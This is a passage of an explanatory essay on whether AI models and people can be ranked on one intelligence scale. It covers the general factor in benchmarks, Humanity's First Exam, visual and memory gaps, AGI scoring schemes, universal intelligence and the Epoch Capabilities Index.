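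Training data is a more promising explanation. Krakauer notes that developers train models on overlapping collections of internet text. A model trained on more of that text will score higher in both law and medicine, so the two scores will correlate even if legal knowledge doesn't help with medical questions. A longer education has a similar effect on people. This explanation fits the correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 between the knowledge tests, which are far higher than those between most of the other tests.

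Developers' choices must also contribute to the correlations, because models are not a random sample of possible AI systems. Companies design each model to improve on the last, and they know which benchmarks customers will look at. A model that improved in mathematics but got worse at everything else might never be released. DeepMind's AlphaGo was better than any human at the board game go and could do nothing else. If such specialised systems took the same tests as language models, the correlations would be much weaker, but they are left out of the sample because they cannot take most of the tests.

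The choice of benchmarks affects the size of the factor. The largest first component, Krakauer's 90%, came from five written tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, while the most varied set of benchmarks gave about half. Benchmarks also drop out of use once every leading model gets nearly full marks.

The evidence does not settle how much of the general factor is deep and how much is contingent. The best argument for a deep explanation is that early language models learned only to predict text, yet overtook specialised programs on one language task after another. Epoch AI regards Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent view, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training material as stronger evidence. That spending would make sense if each skill needed its own training but, as Epoch AI admits, it would also make sense if the training carried over to other skills.

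Researchers would probably learn more from training otherwise identical models with and without practice in one skill than from further correlations. Epoch AI suggests looking for a benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether scores on it follow the general dimension. But outsiders do not know what was in a model's training data, so they cannot tell what is unusual for that model.

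The answer matters for forecasts. In a deep world, progress on a few skills would improve the rest without separate work on them. In a contingent world, AI systems could still improve at everything, but only as long as developers could afford to work on each skill separately.

### Why the factor cannot rank people against models

These results don't show whether a model ranks above or below a person, however large the first component is. A general factor describes how scores vary together within a group, not how high they are. If three models scored 1%, 2% and 3% respectively on every test, their scores would have a perfect general factor. Ilić and Gignac mention studies that found general factors in dogs, orangutans and deer, but beating all other dogs on every test doesn't give a dog an IQ on the human scale.

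A made-up example shows that the problem remains even if both groups have a perfect general factor. Three models and three people take a knowledge test and a puzzle test:

| | Knowledge | Puzzles | Plain total | Total with puzzles counted twice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 | 70 | 30 | 100 | 130 |
| Model 2 | 80 | 40 | 120 | 160 |
| Model 3 | 90 | 50 | 140 | 190 |
| Person 1 | 30 | 60 | 90 | 150 |
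| Person 2 | 40 | 70 | 110 | 180 |
| Person 3 | 50 | 80 | 130 | 210 |

Among the models, the two tests correlate perfectly, and Model 3 ranks first whatever weight each test gets. The same is true of Person 3 among the people. But when all six are ranked together, Model 3 comes first on the plain total, and Person 3 comes first if puzzles count twice. Data from within either group cannot show which weighting is right, because every weighting gives the same order within a group. Pooling the six does not help either, because the two tests then correlate at −0.63 and the positive manifold disappears.

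In this example, the loadings are the same in both groups, since each step up the ranking adds 10 points on both tests. Only the intercepts differ, with a person scoring 70 points higher on the puzzles than a model with the same level of knowledge. So even if a study found the same factor with the same loadings in people and models, that would not be enough to rank people against models.

There is also little reason to expect the general factor in AI models to be the same as the one in people. Models differ in release date, number of parameters and amount of training. People have no release date or parameter count, so these can't explain why one adult is better than another at both vocabulary and block puzzles. The two factors could still measure something similar despite having different causes, but studies of models alone cannot show that they do.

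If a model beat a person on every test, its overall score would be higher under any positive weighting, and nobody would need a general factor to rank them.

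## Where do AI systems still fall below people?

No AI system yet beats people on every kind of test. The best models of late 2026 can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but they still sometimes miscount the mugs in a photograph. This unevenness is often called jaggedness. Models now fall short mostly at interpreting images, retaining new information and getting easy things right every time. Some gaps have closed within months, so lists of AI weaknesses go out of date quickly.

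### Right every time

In November 2026, Google researchers released Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark of 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One question shows some coffee mugs, and the task is to count those at the front with no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign, and the task is to name the colour of the third letter of each word. The questions come in 136 families of four, each made up of a seed question and three close variants of it.

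*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models. On a single try, the best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When a model had to be right on every try and every variant, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The weakest of the 18 scored 18.6%.

Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that, under the strict rule, a model gets credit for a family of four questions only if it gives 16 correct answers, four to each question. The researchers sampled six answers to each question, without web search or code. The standard way to score four attempts from six samples is to calculate the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six are all correct. One wrong answer among the six lowers that chance to 5/15, which removes two-thirds of the credit.

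If a model's errors were independent, its chance of 16 correct answers in a row would be its single-try score raised to the power of 16:

| | Single try | All 16 correct if errors were independent | All 16 correct, observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
| Range of the best five | 96% to 98% | 52% to 72% | 80.5% to 92.4% |

The best models are therefore much more consistent than they would be if their errors were random. Their errors cluster in a few families. GPT-6.2 Astra lost credit equivalent to about 10 of the 136 families. If all its wrong answers were in those 10, it was wrong about 29% of the time in them, though its errors were probably spread a little more widely.

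The best five models all scored 100% on every family of questions when one success in several tries was enough. They can answer these questions, but not reliably. That matters to anyone who wants a model to work unsupervised. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, points out that small error rates compound over a long task. If a model got each step right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would fail more than half of all 23-step tasks.

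### Questions chosen for their failures

The 97% comes from questions modeled on known AI errors, so it does not estimate how often models answer easy questions correctly in general. Kelly and colleagues collected social-media posts that mocked elementary AI errors, sorted the errors into types and wrote new questions of each type. They kept a seed question only if at least one of five models, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to find the question simple, easy for people without expertise, and shocking for a leading model to fail. The same models would presumably make fewer mistakes on everyday questions picked at random.

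A question can pass this filter even if the models usually answer it correctly. Suppose each of the five models answers a question correctly 95% of the time. Across their 20 answers, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Many seeds may therefore have qualified because of an occasional error rather than a lasting weakness. The filter also lowers those five models' scores more than later models' scores, so comparing the two groups would exaggerate recent progress.

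A second filter favoured people. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each seed in the final set correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. If that average refers to the same seeds, about 37% of them received one wrong answer from the four raters. The best models beat the raters on a single attempt, even though the researchers had picked questions that people could answer and models got wrong.

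The human figure is for one attempt, so it can't be compared with the 85.8%. If their errors were independent, people who are right 90.8% of the time would give 16 correct answers in a row only 21% of the time. That is surely too low, because someone who has counted the mugs correctly once will usually do it again. GPT-6.2 Astra got all 16 right about as often as we would expect if it had given only three and a half independent answers. People would pass about 71% of families if their errors clustered to the same degree. More careful raters might do much better, since some of the errors probably came from inattention. Humanity's First Exam is good evidence that leading models fail at things within their ability, but weak evidence that they do so more often than people.

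### What a picture implies

Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam. Misjudged positions, directions and paths accounted for 31% of all errors, and miscounted objects for 23%. The share of visual errors is high partly because 316 of the 544 questions include an image, but images also produced about twice as many errors per question as text. More reasoning time, which helps a great deal on text, helped far less with images.

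The human advantage is much larger on questions about what a scene implies. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) presents a benchmark of 522 questions about photographs and video clips, which the startup built with the data company Scale AI. The test-taker might have to tell the wind's direction from a flag, or judge whether two more books would fit on a shelf. People scored 93.1%, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%. The gap was widest on social understanding, such as recognizing what people in a picture intend, where people scored 89.1% and GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1%.

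Elorian published six sample questions on which GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash all gave the same wrong answer three times out of three. These errors look more like things the models can't do than occasional slips, although Elorian no doubt chose striking examples. The company develops visual AI, so it has an interest in showing that rival models perform badly on visual tasks. Its results also leave out Gemini 4, GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2. The gap was already shrinking, as GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.0% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 46.6%.

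Other gaps of this kind have closed. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, a model draws a flat's floor plan from about 20 photographs of the interior. Gemini 4 Carbon and the human baseline both score 0.586, on a scale where random drawing scores 0 and a perfect plan scores 1. SimpleBench is a text benchmark of more than 200 trick questions and everyday reasoning problems. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%. SimpleBench's makers have since crossed out a statement on its site that this beat every model, the best being Claude Fable at 81.9%.

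### Different mistakes on the same test

Neuropsychologists use short tests to find out which mental ability an injury or illness has damaged. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* adapts three of these tests into a benchmark for language models, NeuroCognition, and compares ten models from 2025 with small groups of people.

The first test is Raven's matrices, shown as pictures or as patterns of letters and symbols. The second tests spatial working memory. Tokens are hidden in 8 or 12 boxes, and the player opens one box at a time, trying not to go back to boxes that must be empty. The score is the share of tokens found, multiplied by one minus the rate of avoidable errors, so a player who finds every token but makes 4 avoidable errors in 40 guesses gets 0.9. The third, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, measures how well someone adapts when rules change. The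 player matches cards by colour, shape or number, is told only whether each match was right, and has to notice when the rule changes. Completing a rule takes 5 correct matches in a row, and the score for that rule is 5 divided by the number of guesses taken.

When the tests were in text, the best models equalled or beat people on all three. On the multiple-choice text matrices, Grok 4 Fast solved 69% and GPT-5 54%, while nine people averaged 43%. The models did worse when the tests used images. GPT-5 scored 0.63 on the box test from images alone and 0.99 when it also had a text description that added no information about the boxes. People did about equally well on that test in either format.

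People and models also found different parts of the box test difficult. Eleven people averaged 0.90 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves, so their main difficulty was remembering the moves. The models always had the record, but several still scored near zero on the harder image version. On the card test, the weaker models made most of their errors after they had found the right rule, drifting away from it or returning to one that had already failed.

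Some results varied between runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three identical runs of the easy box test with images, with a standard deviation of 0.38, so a single run could have made it look either competent or unable to do the task.

The study's claim that models struggle with images "while humans do not" is less well supported for the matrix puzzles. People solved 81% of the picture puzzles and about 43% of the text ones, but these were different puzzles, and the text ones may have been harder. The 81% also comes from an earlier study with other participants. The models tested are now old. Leading models now score as well on Tracking AI's matrix puzzles when given images as when given descriptions, and results on Humanity's First Exam suggest that vision has improved greatly but is still the models' weakest point.

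### Ten abilities, one of them at zero

The most systematic comparison with people uses the broad abilities that psychologists find in human test scores. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the level of its mental abilities. It scores an AI out of 10 on each of ten abilities adapted from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, and a total of 100 means AGI. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that the ten leave out six physical or sensory abilities, such as touch and smell, that appear in a longer list by McGrew, a co-author of the definition.

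There is no fixed set of questions. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks for each ability, and anyone can check by hand whether a system solves them. They published two profiles:

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
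| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, which is the ability to learn something new and keep it, such as the plot of a story or a correction from a user. A language model's adjustable numbers normally stay fixed after training, so it loses what it picks up in a conversation unless software saves that information and feeds it back later. Both models scored 4 on retrieval, which covers how well a model uses stored knowledge, including whether it avoids making up facts.

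These figures describe GPT-5, which is now several generations old. No newer profile seems to have replaced them, since *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still uses Hendrycks and colleagues' scores. A current model would almost certainly score higher on reasoning and vision. Its score for memory storage would depend on whether saved notes count. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, regards long inputs and external retrieval as ways to "fake persistence", but people also rely on diaries and notebooks, and we don't consider that faking. It would be more useful to test whether a model with its notes can do what a person does from memory, as models with memory features did in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

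The scale also stops at the level of an educated adult. GPT-5 got all 10 points for mathematics, and a model that proves open conjectures would get the same 10. The total can therefore measure only how far a system falls short of people. Hendrycks and colleagues say that current systems are narrower than educated people but far smarter at some tasks.

### What an average hides

Because the ten abilities have equal weight, a model with no long-term memory storage can still score 90. Reynolds doubts that such a system could be called generally intelligent. The difficulty affects any single figure for an uneven profile, as some invented scores show:

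| Task (score out of 100) | Person | AI system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 65 | 95 |
| Arithmetic | 60 | 100 |
| Solving puzzles | 75 | 80 |
| Counting objects in a photograph | 80 | 70 |
| Recalling last week's conversation | 70 | 5 |
| **Average** | **70** | **70** |
| **Lowest score** | **60** | **5** |
| **Tasks won** | **2** | **3** |

The person and the AI system have the same average score. The person's lowest score is higher than the system's, but the system outscores the person on more tasks. If scores were capped at the person's level, as in the AGI score, the system would reach 79% of the human standard, because its surplus in knowledge and arithmetic would no longer count.

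An average makes sense if strength in one task can make up for weakness in another, as when a company can send each job to whoever does it best. The lowest score matters more in a job that needs all five abilities at once. Counting wins ignores how large each win is, and the result depends on how finely someone divides the tasks. If arithmetic were split into separate tests of addition and multiplication, the AI system would probably lead by four to two, even though its abilities had not changed.

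Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues for a measure between the average and the minimum. One option is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so weak abilities lower the result more. For GPT-5, the geometric mean is 16%, compared with an ordinary average of 58% (the paper uses a slightly different total from the one above). The harmonic mean, which weak scores lower even further, is 0%. Fourati prefers an average over a range of such means, which is 24%.

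These figures are less informative than they look. The geometric mean of any list that contains a zero is zero, and Fourati gets 16% only by replacing GPT-5's memory score of zero with a millionth of full marks. A thousandth would have given about 31%. Fourati also points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on the second version of ARC-AGI, but the formula and the benchmark measure different things, so the match is poor support for the formula. The broader criticism is fair, since GPT-5's average doesn't show that one of the ten abilities is missing altogether.

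### People are uneven too

All these comparisons measure AI systems against people, and a profile of abilities is uneven only relative to some standard. Measured against a language model, people have severe deficits. Most adults can repeat only about seven digits after hearing them once, while a model can reproduce pages of text from its input. Few people can multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads, and hardly anyone reads a hundred languages.

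Someone could easily build a reverse version of Humanity's First Exam by collecting questions that models find trivial, keeping those that at least one of five people got wrong, and requiring 16 correct answers in a row. People would do terribly on it, but that would reveal very little about human intelligence. The text matrices in NeuroCognition are a partial example, since people solved fewer than half the puzzles and several models did better.

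Whether AI systems are faster than people depends on which tasks are counted. Models write a page in seconds and would be far faster than people on a test of only reading and writing. But GPT-5 got only 3 of the 10 points for speed in the AGI score, which also covers reaction times and moving a pointer.

The two kinds of unevenness have different practical consequences. People have arranged schools and workplaces around what people can do, so nobody loses a job for failing to multiply six-digit numbers, and a calculator can do it for them. But a worker who forgot every instruction overnight would struggle almost anywhere. Tools can also compensate for some of the machines' weaknesses, but so far they have not made models reliable at interpreting images. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), models answer questions about scientific images and can use code and image-inspection tools. The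 best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, was right on all three attempts for 103 of the 161 tasks. Many people would also fail this test, which is much harder than counting mugs, so the result doesn't show that people do better, only that tools have not yet fixed this weakness in models.

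## Can people and AI systems be ranked on one scale?

Ranking an AI system above or below a person requires a scale that can cover both, but IQ has an upper limit because it reflects a person's place among other people. With about 8.3 billion people alive, first place corresponds to a z score of about 6.33, which is an IQ of 195. Including everyone who has ever lived, perhaps 117 billion people, would raise the limit only to about 201.

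An IQ of 1,000 therefore has no defined meaning. On the normal curve, about 1 person in 10⁷⁸⁴ would have it, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. If two AI systems both beat every living person on a test, one narrowly and one by a huge margin, comparing them with people could show only that both belong above an IQ of 195. Someone could add points for harder puzzles, as Tracking AI seems to do above 145, but those points would no longer correspond to a rank among people.

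### Order without amounts

Whether another scale could do better depends on which comparisons its numbers are supposed to allow. An ordinal scale gives only an order. An interval scale also has equal steps, so going from 10°C to 20°C is the same increase as going from 20°C to 30°C. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so "twice as much" is meaningful for weight, but not for degrees Celsius, which lack a true zero.

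*Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (Brock, 2026) compares IQ with the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by their ability to scratch one another. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, but diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard.

Equal steps in IQ can hide unequal steps in intelligence in the same way. Suppose a town ranks its runners and converts the ranks to a "running quotient", using the same curve as IQ. The average runner covers 100 metres in 16 seconds and gets 100. A runner at the 84th percentile takes 14 seconds and gets 115, and one at the 98th takes 13 seconds and gets 130. The first 15 points correspond to two seconds and the next 15 to one. We can compare these steps because running time is measured in seconds. Intelligence has no such unit, so nobody can tell whether the step from 100 to 115 is larger or smaller than the step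 from 115 to 130.

Psychologists still average IQs and use them in regressions, which treats the steps between scores as equal. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) explains that the results are usually sensible anyway, because the statistical methods still work when the steps are quite unequal. Most of the conclusions, such as that one group tends to score higher than another, also depend only on the order of the scores.

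Brock's objection goes further and draws on a 1997 paper by the psychologist Joel Michell. Michell argued that an attribute is a quantity only if larger amounts of it consist of smaller ones, as a two-metre plank is as long as two one-metre planks laid end to end. Length and mass have this structure, unlike nationality. Michell complained that psychologists began assigning numbers to mental abilities without first finding out whether those abilities have this structure.

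This is a good reply to claims about amounts of intelligence. Brock quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If so, every tenfold increase in resources would add the same amount of intelligence, which nobody could test without a scale that has equal steps. But the claim that machines will be more intelligent than people requires only a ranking. People could show that diamond is harder than topaz by scratching one with the other long before they could measure how much harder it is.

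### When one mind outranks another

Even an order is hard to establish for something with many parts. One mind outranks another beyond dispute only if it is at least as good at everything and better at something. Mathematicians call this kind of ranking a partial order, because it leaves some pairs unranked. Some invented scores on two tasks show how this happens:

| | Mathematics | Interpreting pictures | Average, equal weights | Average, pictures count three times |
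| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person | 40 | 90 | 65 | 77.5 |
| Older AI system | 90 | 60 | 75 | 67.5 |
| Newer AI system | 95 | 92 | 93.5 | 92.75 |

The newer system beats the person on both tasks, so it ranks higher whatever the weights. The older system beats the person when the tasks count equally but loses when pictures count three times as much as mathematics. If mathematics has weight *w* and pictures have weight 1 − *w*, the older system averages 60 + 30*w* and the person averages 90 − 50*w*, so the older system ranks higher only when *w* is above 0.375. Whether *w* should be above or below 0.375 depends on what somebody wants the two minds to do, so studying them more closely would not settle it.

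The technology writer Kevin Kelly made the best-known version of this argument in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his website, The Technium. He argued that because intelligence has many dimensions, it makes no sense to call a machine smarter than people. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly expected AI systems to be just as unlike people and far better at some kinds of thinking, but he did not expect any single system to do everything better.

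Kelly was criticizing a view of intelligence that had long been popular among people who worry about AI. Yudkowsky (2008), in *My Childhood Role Model*, drew intelligence as a line on which the village idiot and Einstein are almost at the same point, because their brains have nearly the same design. That is a reasonable point about how similar people are, but it does not show that other kinds of mind belong on the same line, since two brains can differ in design without either being better overall.

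Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, replied to Kelly in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. He gave the example of playing centre field in baseball, which takes running, throwing and several kinds of hitting. Every major-league centre fielder is better than Felten at all of these, so each is a better centre fielder than he is, even though the skill has many dimensions. He expected machines to surpass people gradually, in one dimension after another.

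A reader objected in the comments that the skills of a centre fielder are well known and easy to measure, while the skills that make up intelligence are not. The objection is fair, because anyone who wants to deny that machines are ahead can look for another ability to add to the list. But Felten is right that having many dimensions makes a ranking harder to establish without making it meaningless.

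Kelly also argued that engineers always face trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialised one. Even if he is right, a general system could lose to a different specialised program at each task and still beat people at all of them. Language models have shown little trade-off so far, since those that do better on one benchmark usually do better on others.

Requiring a lead on every task is also too strict for ordinary purposes. People would not count as more intelligent than squirrels, because squirrels are better at finding buried acorns. A weighted average avoids this problem, and it can give the same ranking even when the weights change a lot. Suppose an AI system leads a person by 20 points on 19 tasks and trails by 60 points on a twentieth. The system has the higher average as long as the twentieth task gets less than a quarter of the total weight.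 Someone could give that task more weight and rank the person first, but most people would not.

Scott Alexander defends this looser use of the word in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He describes concepts as bundles of useful correlations. We can say that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother without needing a single essence of strength. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns against building superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field). On the book's website, *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?* accepts that the answer is no, but maintains that there are still levels of intelligence that AI has not reached.

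The comparison with Tyson works because every sensible way of weighing up strength gives the same answer. Sensible ways of weighing up intelligence still give different answers when we compare a current AI system with an educated adult. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, argues that AI systems are likely to combine superhuman and subhuman performance even within a single field, and that general intelligence cannot be reduced to one linear quantity without arbitrary choices. This argument is strongest while AI systems are far ahead of people on some tasks and far behind on others. If they came to lead on nearly every task, the choices would still be arbitrary, but few of them would change the ranking.

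### A score over every possible task

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid choosing tasks by hand. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and includes every environment that a computer could simulate. An agent is anything that takes actions, including a person pressing keys. An environment returns an observation and a reward after each action. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar each time it is right. Almost any game, puzzle or test can be described this way.

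The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all the environments μ. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, which is never more than 1. *K* is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simpler environments count for more.

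Legg and Hutter could not weight the environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They gave simple ones more weight to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. For example, most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of *k*, but its fifth value is 58, which would be wrong on an IQ test.

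Program lengths depend on the language of the program, which the theory calls the reference machine. An invented example with only three environments shows why this matters:

| Environment | Bits in language A | Bits in language B | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First simple game | 3 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Second simple game | 5 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Chess | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
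| **Total in language A** | | | **0.017** | **0.094** |
| **Total in language B** | | | **0.254** | **0.023** |

In language A, the generalist's total is 0.6/2³ + 0.6/2⁵, or 0.094, more than five times the specialist's. Similarly, Legg and Hutter say Deep Blue would score very low because it plays only chess. But language B happens to have a very short command for chess, so the specialist scores much higher than the generalist there, even though both agents behave exactly as they did in language A.

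In many uses of *K*, the choice of language hardly matters. A translation program lets one language run programs written in the other, so switching adds at most a fixed number of bits to *K*. In the formula for universal intelligence, however, those bits are in an exponent, so a difference of 10 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that for any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine puts it as close to the top of the ranking as anyone likes. The proof uses an environment that behaves normally until an agent does something the favoured agent would not do, and then never gives any reward again. This reference machine gives that environment nearly all the weight, so imitating the favoured agent becomes the best policy. The paper uses similar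 means to show that AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine, can score close to the minimum on another.

Leike and Hutter regard these machines as unnatural, and a rigged machine is weak evidence against the rankings that an ordinary programming language would give. But nobody has found a principled way to say which machines are natural. Leike and Hutter describe how Markus Müller tried in 2010 to pick out natural machines by how easily machines simulate one another, but the problem turned out to have no solution. Requiring a machine to be easy to translate into some standard machine doesn't help either, because someone still has to choose the standard.

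Comparing agents without weighting the environments doesn't give a useful ranking either. Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent is at least as good as another in every computable environment and better in at least one. If two agents ever act differently in the same situation, some environment rewards the first agent's choice for ever and gives the second nothing. A person would therefore not outrank a thermostat if outranking required doing at least as well in every environment. Any useful ranking of minds has to leave out some tasks or count some more than others, and a critic who objects to all such choices is objecting to every ranking, including those that nobody doubts.

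Universal intelligence also has practical problems. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) credits Legg and Hutter with showing that a formal measure is possible in principle, but notes that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex. No program can calculate *K* in general, so nobody can work out the exact score of a person or a machine. *Universal Intelligence* does not settle where people would rank. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory input, and Legg and Hutter wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms.

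### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has a more modest aim, which is to compare AI models with one another on the benchmarks they have actually taken. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope α. The model's expected score is

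score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))).

This is a logistic curve, shaped like a stretched S. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 1, a model two units above the difficulty should score 88%, and a model one unit below it should score 27%. With a steeper slope, a small difference in capability changes the score a lot.

A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with both, much as two chess players who have never played each other can be compared through shared opponents. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark.

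The fit does not determine the scale's zero or unit. Predictions stay the same if the same amount is added to every capability and difficulty, or if they are all doubled and the slopes are halved. Ho and colleagues set the zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older language benchmark. On that scale, GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65. For the ECI, Epoch AI stretched and shifted the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, has a score of 130 and GPT-5 has 150. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2.

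These figures are not IQs, although they look like them. About 1 in 2.5 million people would have an IQ of 174 or higher. An ECI of 174 means that a model is 24 points above GPT-5, or 1.2 times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. If Epoch AI had given those two models scores of 0 and 1, the record of 174 would be 2.2. The index has no maximum, and a score of 100 does not represent the average person, because the index includes no people. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test because it tries to capture a broad ability, but calls its absolute values "meaningless by themselves".

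Ho and colleagues say they chose a single number for simplicity and acknowledge that it cannot fully describe what a model can do. The fit was fairly good, explaining on average 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Some errors were systematic, with Claude models doing better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite.

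### Adding people to the index

In August 2026, researchers extended the ECI by adding nine groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. They found that a single scale could not reproduce the scores of both people and models. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and near chance on GPQA's graduate-level science questions, while many models show the reverse pattern. The researchers built a single-scale version by dropping eight benchmarks that people find easy. That removed much of what people are better at, so this version is a poor basis for saying who is ahead.

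Their main version gives each test-taker four abilities and each benchmark four loadings, which determine how much each ability counts. The curve is still logistic, but it uses the weighted sum of the four abilities instead of a single capability, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The researchers also adjusted for guessing, since someone who knows nothing would score about 25% on a test with four options per question.

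Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Repeated runs of the analysis at first produced different sets of abilities, so the researchers added two assumptions. The first required experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists on every ability, and committees to be at least as good as their members. The second was that new models in a family, such as successive versions of Claude Opus, would improve on their predecessors unless the data indicated otherwise. With both assumptions, all ten runs found the same four abilities, and the four-ability version predicted scores withheld from the analysis far better than the single-scale version did.

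| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best models against people, August 2026 | Forecast if trends continue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI puzzles and VPCT, a test of visual physics | Probably above average adults, near skilled generalists, below experts | Pass individual experts by spring 2027 and top performers by mid-2028 |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, chemistry and biology questions | Above every group | Already passed |
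| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks in software and other paid work | About level with skilled generalists | Pass committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Older question-answering | BoolQ, OpenBookQA | Below people, but the newest models have not taken these tests | None |

The models' lead is most certain in science, where the analysis gives a probability of 85% to 95% that they have passed each human group. On a set of chemistry questions, experts scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, experts scored 81% and the best model scored 95%. But the analysis also places every model since 2023 above the human groups, and the models of 2023 were certainly not better scientists than a committee of experts. The researchers conclude that these benchmarks mainly reward broad recall. The chemistry questions cover the whole field, while a chemist knows one part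 of it very well.

The other comparisons are much less certain. Six of the ten runs gave the results in the table. The other four explained the scores equally well but placed the human groups differently. In those runs, the best models were still below the average adult in fluid intelligence and were about to pass every human group in agentic tasks. The data therefore don't show whether AI is above or below the average person on puzzles. Even within the six runs, the 95% intervals for the forecast dates span years, and some extend to 2035. The human results for agentic tasks come from only a few measurements.

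The assumption about experts is reasonable for science questions, but there is no obvious reason why a chemist should be at least as good as any other graduate at puzzles with coloured grids. The researchers assumed this ordering of people rather than deriving it from the scores. The analysis also predates GPT-6 and its results on the ARC-AGI-3 games, so its estimate of fluid intelligence may already be too low for the best models.

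Four abilities describe the difference between people and models better than one does, but they don't determine who is ahead overall. In August 2026 models led in science and experts led in fluid intelligence, so neither can be ranked above the other without weighting the abilities. If the forecasts are right, models will lead every group on the first three abilities by about mid-2028, and the weights on those three will no longer affect the ranking.

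### Steps that depend on the ruler

Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, which is a stronger claim than that it ranks models correctly. In theory, a gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis disputes this, arguing that no existing measure of AI capability has steps of equal size.

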